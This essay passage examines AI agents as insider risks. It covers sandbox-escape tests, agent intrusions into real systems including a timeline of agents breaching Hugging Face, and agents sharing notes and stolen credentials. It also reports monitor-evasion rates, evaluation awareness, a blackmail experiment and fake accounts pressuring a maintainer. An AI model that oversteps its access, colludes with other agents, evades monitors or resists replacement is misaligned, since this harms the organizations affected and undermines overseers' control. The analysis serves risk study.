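Anthropic's more recent tests measure overreach in ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the company's researchers gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, each with something outside it that would help the model finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did.

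Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The rates for the two newer models are much lower than the fifth to a third that O'Rahilly and Kaviani report, probably because they include only cases in which a model used what it found, whereas O'Rahilly and Kaviani also count cases in which it merely reached outside.

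The improvement is large enough to matter in practice. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in a thousand offers a temptation like those in the test. The company would have about four incidents a day at Mythos 5's rate and about one every three days at Mythos 5.2's. Real temptations may be weaker than the planted ones, which would make incidents rarer with either model. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

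O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. At best, that would cut a rate of one in four to one in a hundred. This suggests that models often stay within a boundary once someone explains it, which helps prevent overreach but offers no protection when managers move the boundary themselves.

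### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Models have also gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models did this during tests of their hacking ability. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

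These cases also look like single overreaches. The models gained their access all at once, through one mistake, and had been told that their targets were simulated.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring about break-ins during testing. But most of the records probably came from models without internet access, so four in 481 million doesn't usefully estimate how often models with access will misuse it. A search for signs of internet access would also miss an agent whose permitted access inside a company had slowly become too broad.

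### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows access building up over time, since OpenAI's technical report traces it back to May.

The agents in these tests and training runs worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, though some runs allowed limited browsing. They could download software from an internal store that OpenAI ran for this purpose, and many of them used the same login to it.

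| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent lacked the files for a spreadsheet task, tried to reach the internet through the software store, and failed | No response reported |
| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving notes in the store to ask each other for files | No response reported |
| By May 26 | Agents reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes | An internal team noticed some of this |
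| June 26–July 4 | Agents gained administrator control of the store and kept it | An alert on June 27 led to an investigation, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable | OpenAI took the store offline, removed the shared login from new work, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8–9 | Agents found a new way to leave notes and reached the internet again | No response reported |
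| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 19–20 | Agents running a different model found material left by earlier ones and used it to regain administrator control of the store | An alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI stopped the tests |

The agents were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Once inside, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but that together the actions gave the agents access.

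Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had detected the intrusion by linking several signals. The company found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. When staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material, so staff used an openly available model instead.

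On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. The intrusion had involved GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, but an internal research model had done most of it. In a statement published on July 21 and later updated, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. According to the technical report, however, the alert that started the investigation concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and the company now accepts that some earlier signals could have led it to act sooner. OpenAI stopped training the research model, restricted access to it, and brought in two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior.

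### Was this accumulation?

The agents' access grew over more than two months, mostly without authorization. The notes they left came closest to being authorized, because OpenAI had given the agents the login they used and leaving notes did not require exploiting any flaw. However, OpenAI had intended the login only for fetching software. Almost every important step after the notes involved breaking through a control or using someone else's credentials. Kerviel's case was similar in that it began with conduct that was tolerated and grew through forbidden acts.

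No single agent gathered all this access. Each worked on its own task, and what it learned stayed in the shared store for others to find. On July 10, for example, one agent posted 14 users' credentials there, where agents in later tests could find them. Some of the build-up also happened in the model itself, through training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the period when agents were using the notes and reaching the internet, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website didn't allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task.

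The agents were mostly trying to finish tasks that may have been impossible, and there is little sign that they sought power for its own sake. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had longer to work. A company that gives an agent an impossible task and plenty of time may unintentionally give it a reason to seek more access.

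OpenAI's responses show how a series of incidents can continue even when people notice parts of it. Staff who investigated in June knew the agents were leaving notes and using the store to reach other parts of the network, but judged that the test could continue. In July, responders closed the specific routes the agents had used, and the agents found another within days of the tests restarting. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the notes mattered.

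The incident is weaker evidence about agents in an ordinary office, because OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI's usual instructions and software made models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. OpenAI has a stake in that result, but a reduction is believable, since Anthropic also found that stating the rules helps. The spreadsheet and social media tasks are more worrying for ordinary offices, because neither had anything to do with hacking.

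### The missing case

No published account appears to describe one agent that slowly gained too much access through steps that were all permitted. The closest is Anthropic's remark about Claude's access to the company's internal services, which grew with permission, within about a year, to a level the company would previously have refused. But Anthropic describes a general change in what it allows its agents, without listing the individual grants, and it was clearly considering the total damage a failure could do. If its managers deliberately accepted that total, the change was more like a promotion than a gradual accumulation of access.

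Accumulation of excess rights by agents could be common despite the lack of reported cases. Companies publish reports about break-ins because someone suffers harm and other organizations need to know. An agent that has been granted too many rights harms nobody until something goes wrong, and the report would then probably focus on the final mistake. Studies of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also found evidence that software accounts in general collect excess rights, which gives some reason to expect the same of agents' accounts.

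Time may also be part of the explanation. Agents with broad access are new, so few have been in one position for the two years that Marta's rights took to build up. An agent's access can keep building up even though companies often replace the model behind it. The company will usually want the agent to keep working without interruption, so it has a reason to leave the account, connections, saved passwords and notes as they were.

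## Where the comparison with human insiders fails

A company can replace the model behind an AI agent and leave the agent's account, credentials, files and duties unchanged, which no employer can do with a person. Specialists who study AI insiders accept that there are many such differences but disagree about how much they matter.

### Two views of the AI insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo and colleagues base their claim that the risks from AI and human insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" on how US agencies define insider risk. Those definitions cover harm done through authorized access, whether or not it is intended, so a model can count as an insider risk even if nobody knows its motives. AI models now have such access in government. In experiments, they have sabotaged tasks, disclosed information and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and they also make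 ordinary mistakes.

Pistillo and colleagues even suggest that models could currently be the greater risk, because existing insider-risk programs may not cover them.

The comparison with human insiders holds for harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But similar harm is a weak reason to expect the same safeguards to work. Fire and theft can both empty a warehouse, but a guard dog helps only against theft. Some of the measures that Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt, such as intervening when an employee seems likely to do harm, rely on knowing how people behave. Their specific proposals for AI (testing, monitoring and controls that still work if a model evades both) rely much less on that knowledge.

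Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, also want to borrow from the methods used on people, but they warn that the differences are profound enough to make any comparison dangerous. They describe human insiders by five variables and apply each to AI:

| Variable | In a person | In an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether the person knows an act is illicit and does it anyway | A harmful aim may come from the design or the instructions, or emerge without either | Poorly |
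| External influence | Whether an outsider, such as a hostile state, directs or manipulates the person | An outsider may plant instructions or tamper with the system | Well |
| Covertness | How well the person hides illicit acts | The agent works fast and may have learned from every published insider case | Well for illicit acts, but permitted steps need no hiding |
| Timing | Whether the person became a danger before or after joining, with most known cases after | The fault may exist before deployment or arise from new data or edited instructions | Mostly |
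| Access | What the person can legitimately reach, which tends to grow | Often more data than any employee could read, and it can grow too | Well |

The last column is a judgment about Martin and Mercer's comparison. Their own view is more optimistic. They think all five variables make sense for AI, and they add vulnerability to manipulation, physical presence and accountability.

The comparison holds well for access, and authorized accumulation mostly means gaining access. In one of the paper's examples, an agent persuades a manager to expand its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise. Marta's manager gave her access rights for much the same reason, although she never had to ask.

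Whether the comparison fails on intentionality is harder to judge. Martin and Mercer argue that language models do not scheme, because they lack consciousness in the human sense. But a firm can look for signs that an agent is hiding something without knowing whether the agent is conscious. The firm does need to know what those signs are, and they may differ from the signs a person leaves.

### Motive and deterrence

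Employers discourage insider crime partly by making people afraid of losing their jobs, pensions or freedom. An AI agent has no salary or career, and no court can send it to prison. Martin and Mercer would therefore aim deterrence at outsiders, by trying to convince hostile states and criminals that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public.

Investigators can also look for signs of a motive. Debts, grudges and unexplained spending can draw attention to an employee before anyone notices that money is missing. An agent shows no such signs, so a firm has to judge it by what it does and what it can access.

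Debt can lead an honest employee to become dishonest, but an AI agent does not face that pressure. Its behaviour can still change when the developer updates the model or when well-meaning staff keep editing its instructions. Martin and Mercer call the second problem "prompt-rot". A firm can record the date of every such change and retest the agent afterwards, whereas it may never hear about an employee's debts.

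Telling employees that the firm is watching them is an easy way to deter misconduct, but with agents it may backfire. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew about a monitor, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on monitoring research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and AI developers. If an agent behaves as before and only writes less, the warning reduces the evidence available to the monitor without preventing any misconduct.

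Some models do act as if they had something to lose. In the blackmail experiments of 2025, a model that was about to be replaced threatened its user. A firm could try to exploit this by threatening to replace agents that misbehave, but it would be relying on a trait that makes agents more dangerous.

Deterring the people who grant the access makes more sense. Martin and Mercer point out that there is no agreement on who should be responsible for what an AI system does. If the finance manager were personally responsible for everything an agent did with its access rights, the manager would have a reason to ask what those rights allowed in combination. The manager might also refuse useful requests, since people are usually blamed more for a theft than for a delay.

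### Copies of the same model

Suppose one employee in 2,000 is dishonest. A firm with 10,000 employees should expect five dishonest ones and has a 99% chance of at least one. Suppose instead that one model in 2,000 has a fault that makes it steal, and that a firm runs 10,000 copies of a single model. The expected number of faulty copies is still five, but 1,999 out of 2,000 such firms have none, and the remaining firm has 10,000.

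Human base rates are therefore a poor guide to agents. The earlier calculation about false alarms treated employees as independent, so catching one thief was no reason to suspect the others. But if one copy of a model steals, the firm has reason to suspect every copy. It can also correct every copy at once, which is impossible with people.

Real faults are rarely so all-or-nothing. In a hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs and stayed within bounds in the other 34, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This rate describes one model in one exercise, without its usual safeguards against hacking, so it can't be compared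 with the share of employees who are dishonest.

The two-person rule depends on the two people making different mistakes. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 5% of false invoices:

| How the two approvers' errors are related | False invoices that both accept |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% |
| Four-fifths of the errors shared | About 4% |
| All errors shared | 5% |

If both approvers are copies of one model, and certain invoices reliably fool that model, the second approval adds almost no protection. The same problem affects monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one AI agent typically reviews the actions and reasoning of another. A fault that leads an agent to take too much access could also lead its monitor to accept that behavior.

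Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, much as human colleagues do. This should help, but vendors train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may make the same mistakes. After the AISI exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in other providers' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from every major provider it tested were at least somewhat willing to do the kind of harm associated with insiders (text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). A firm that wants approvers whose errors are independent may do better to make one of them a person,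 provided that the person really checks.

Copies can also share a fault that appears only in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this "context-dependent" misalignment separately from "pervasive" misalignment, and rates unknown severe misalignment of the second kind as very unlikely in the models it covers. But copies that do the same work meet the same circumstances. If the pressure of closing the accounts triggers a fault, every payment agent in the firm could show it on the last day of the month, even if none showed it in tests earlier that month.

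### Speed

Marta's rights grew only as fast as her managers approved them, and an agent's will too if a person makes each decision. She needed 19 months to gain control of the firm's payments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems within hours, but they didn't wait for permission, so comparing them with Marta exaggerates how much faster an agent would accumulate authorized rights. An agent could gain those rights faster if the firm let software approve routine requests. With five requests made an hour apart, it could collect all of Marta's rights in an afternoon.

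Many checks on people are scheduled weeks or months apart. A quarterly access review would come too late for that agent, and so would the cumulative test, which took about 29 weeks to detect a small, lasting change in a clerk's weekly activity. The firm could take hourly readings instead, which would cut the 29 weeks to 29 hours, but false alarms would also become more frequent. At a rate of one false alarm in 740 readings, the firm would get one every 14 years for the clerk, but one a month for an agent that works around the clock. With 100 such agents, it would get about three a day.

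Detection also has to happen while the agent is working, and even specialists have not always done this. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and started monitoring the tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing only around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

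A firm can also slow an agent's accumulation of rights, for example by allowing changes to them only on the first Monday of the month, when someone reviews them all together. The delay doesn't harm the agent, though it might harm the people who need its work.

### Who would report an agent

Tips are the main way fraud is discovered, and they depend on people who notice something odd and care enough to report it. Marta's colleagues share an office with her, so they might notice that she never takes a holiday or won't let anyone else run the monthly report, and they might resent it. Far fewer people watch an agent work, and most of them see only its results. They would probably be grateful if it took over a task that everyone disliked.

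This loss matters more for theft than for accumulation, because permitted access seldom prompts tips. Even for theft, the loss is partial, since suppliers will still complain if an agent diverts their payments, just as they would if Marta did. Accumulation does sometimes draw objections from people who have lost duties to an ambitious coworker, but an employee who has handed tedious duties to an agent has less reason to object.

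Other agents might take the place of colleagues. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally interact with their users rather than with each other, but this is no longer true. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe how OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before the attack on Hugging Face, so agents can act as accomplices.

It is less clear whether AI agents would make good informants. In some experiments, models have tried to report information without telling the people who deployed them, and Pistillo and colleagues list this among the behaviors that could amount to a leak. Yet an employer that wants tips about fraud asks its staff to do something similar. A firm could reduce the conflict by giving its agents an internal channel for reporting concerns and telling them to use only that. If the agents are copies of one model, though, they may all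 miss the same problem.

### What an organization can do with an agent

Organizations can also do things with agents that would be impossible or illegal with employees.

A firm can keep full *logs* of an agent's work, including every command it runs, every file it opens and often the reasoning it writes before acting. It has no such record for Marta. But somebody still has to find the important parts of the logs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the four intrusions by its models after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Because there were so many, it used an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case. Staff found these by chance in August while collecting material for outside investigators. The intrusion had happened in January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months.

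Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record. Researchers at AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can work out without writing anything down, 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems. An agent that can reason this much without writing may leave no written record of why it asked for a right.

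Another of the AISI tests used a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Although the researchers had switched off its usual safeguards, it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor detected almost every attempt that required the most complicated actions. These results are consistent with Mills's (2026) observation, in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

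In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This hinders the detection of authorized accumulation less than the detection of sabotage. To detect accumulation, a firm mainly needs a list of who granted each right, when and why, which doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. The firm should keep the list where the agent can't edit it, because OpenAI has reported that its agents have tried to alter their own records.

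*Repeatable tests* are another advantage. Nobody could put Kerviel back at his desk in 2005 to see whether he would do it again. Järviniemi and colleagues came close to this with Mythos 5 by running it in simulated copies of the original exercise. It often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people, so an interview would have given a false picture of how it would act.

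Models often suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Anthropic found in its own analysis that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

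Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real work, whereas a clerk might behave better during an audit. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but explaining the test's purpose did, and performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong. A firm therefore can't correct for the problem by marking every test result down.

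Tests also have to cover threats that build up from one session to the next. Chu surveyed 116 papers on the security of AI agents and found no benchmark for such threats. A benchmark should be easier to build for agents than for people, because a tester could put an agent through two years of Marta's requests in a day.

An organization can cancel an AI agent's credentials at once, without notice or a hearing, while San Francisco had to wait days for Terry Childs to give up his passwords. But the organization has to know which credentials exist and notice that something is wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see. The older problem of dependence also remains. If nobody at the organization remembers how to check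 invoices, cutting off the agent stops the payments.

A firm can also *limit memory* by deleting an agent's notes when a task ends, whereas Marta will always remember what she learned while covering for her colleague. This works because most agents store their notes as text that people can read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, warns that future systems may store memories in formats that people can't easily interpret, or keep changing the model itself between sessions. Removing one piece of information would then be much harder. Managers also have a reason to let an agent keep its notes, because they make the agent more useful.

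Finally, *privacy* puts fewer limits on monitoring an agent. The law in many countries restricts how closely employers may watch their staff, but an agent has no private life to protect. Its logs, though, are full of other people's private information, such as customers' letters, a colleague's sick note and whatever employees type to it, so a firm that reads everything an agent sees is also monitoring the people who work with it.

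### Whether Stalin and Moses are good parallels

The historical cases need a separate test, because Stalin and Moses gained power differently from the insiders in the fraud studies. Both relied on legal office, allies and, especially in Moses's case, public standing.

An agent can hardly hold an office the way human insiders such as Robert Moses did. Moses's fixed term protected him even from the mayor, but a firm can switch off an agent whenever it likes. Albania named an AI system a minister in 2025, but the prime minister kept the legal responsibility. The closest equivalent to Moses's protection would be a long vendor contract that made the agent expensive to switch off. Its purpose would be to protect the vendor's income, just as the bond contracts in Moses's case existed to protect the lenders.

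But an agent could do much of the work that made those offices powerful. Moses gained his independence by drafting laws that other people passed. An agent could do the same without holding an office, as long as an official signs what it drafts. A manager who approves a 60-page access policy after reading the agent's summary is in much the same position as the legislators who passed Moses's drafts in 1937.

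An agent could also gain power by influencing which people are appointed. Suppose a firm asks an agent to shortlist candidates for IT director, and the new director later decides what the agent may access. This is a small version of the circular flow of power, and the agent doesn't need to be ambitious for it to happen. If the agent gives extra credit for experience with AI, the firm will tend to hire directors who are comfortable giving agents more access.

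Alliances are harder for an agent to form. Zinoviev and Kamenev kept Stalin in his post because they expected him to be useful against Trotsky. An agent that the firm may replace next month has little to offer in such a bargain. But if Harris is right, many provincial secretaries supported the leadership because it protected them from local enemies, rather than out of personal loyalty to Stalin. A manager who can meet this year's targets only with an agent's help has a similar reason to oppose restrictions on it, even if neither proposes a deal.

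An agent can also invent allies. In the most serious run of the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. Stalin needed real delegates to outvote his rivals, but a maintainer who deals with strangers online may have no easy way to tell whether the accounts supporting a change belong to different people.

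A model can have public standing, although it belongs to the product more than to any one agent. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that the model had tried to win them over. An agent inside a firm is unlikely to be that popular, but one department may like it enough that a manager hesitates to remove it.

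In seeking political power, a person who uses agents resembles a human insider more closely than an agent acting alone does. The person can hold office, make alliances and win public support, while the agents supply labor. Stalin's Secretariat was too overworked to choose most officials carefully, but with agents it could have read every official's file before each posting. Moses's engineers, paid with toll money, often gave him the only finished plan. An official today might use agents to get a similar advantage without that money.

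Agents would also help an official's opponents. An agent could have warned the legislators of 1937 within seconds that Moses's bridge authority might never have to close. The benefit depends on whether anyone asks an agent, and on whether opponents have agents as capable as the official's.

Stalin could not fully rely on his supporters. Uglanov, the Moscow party secretary, turned against him, for example. An AI agent that faithfully follows its user's instructions would not do this. Its obedience makes it less dangerous as an insider, but it also gives an ambitious official a staff that never refuses.
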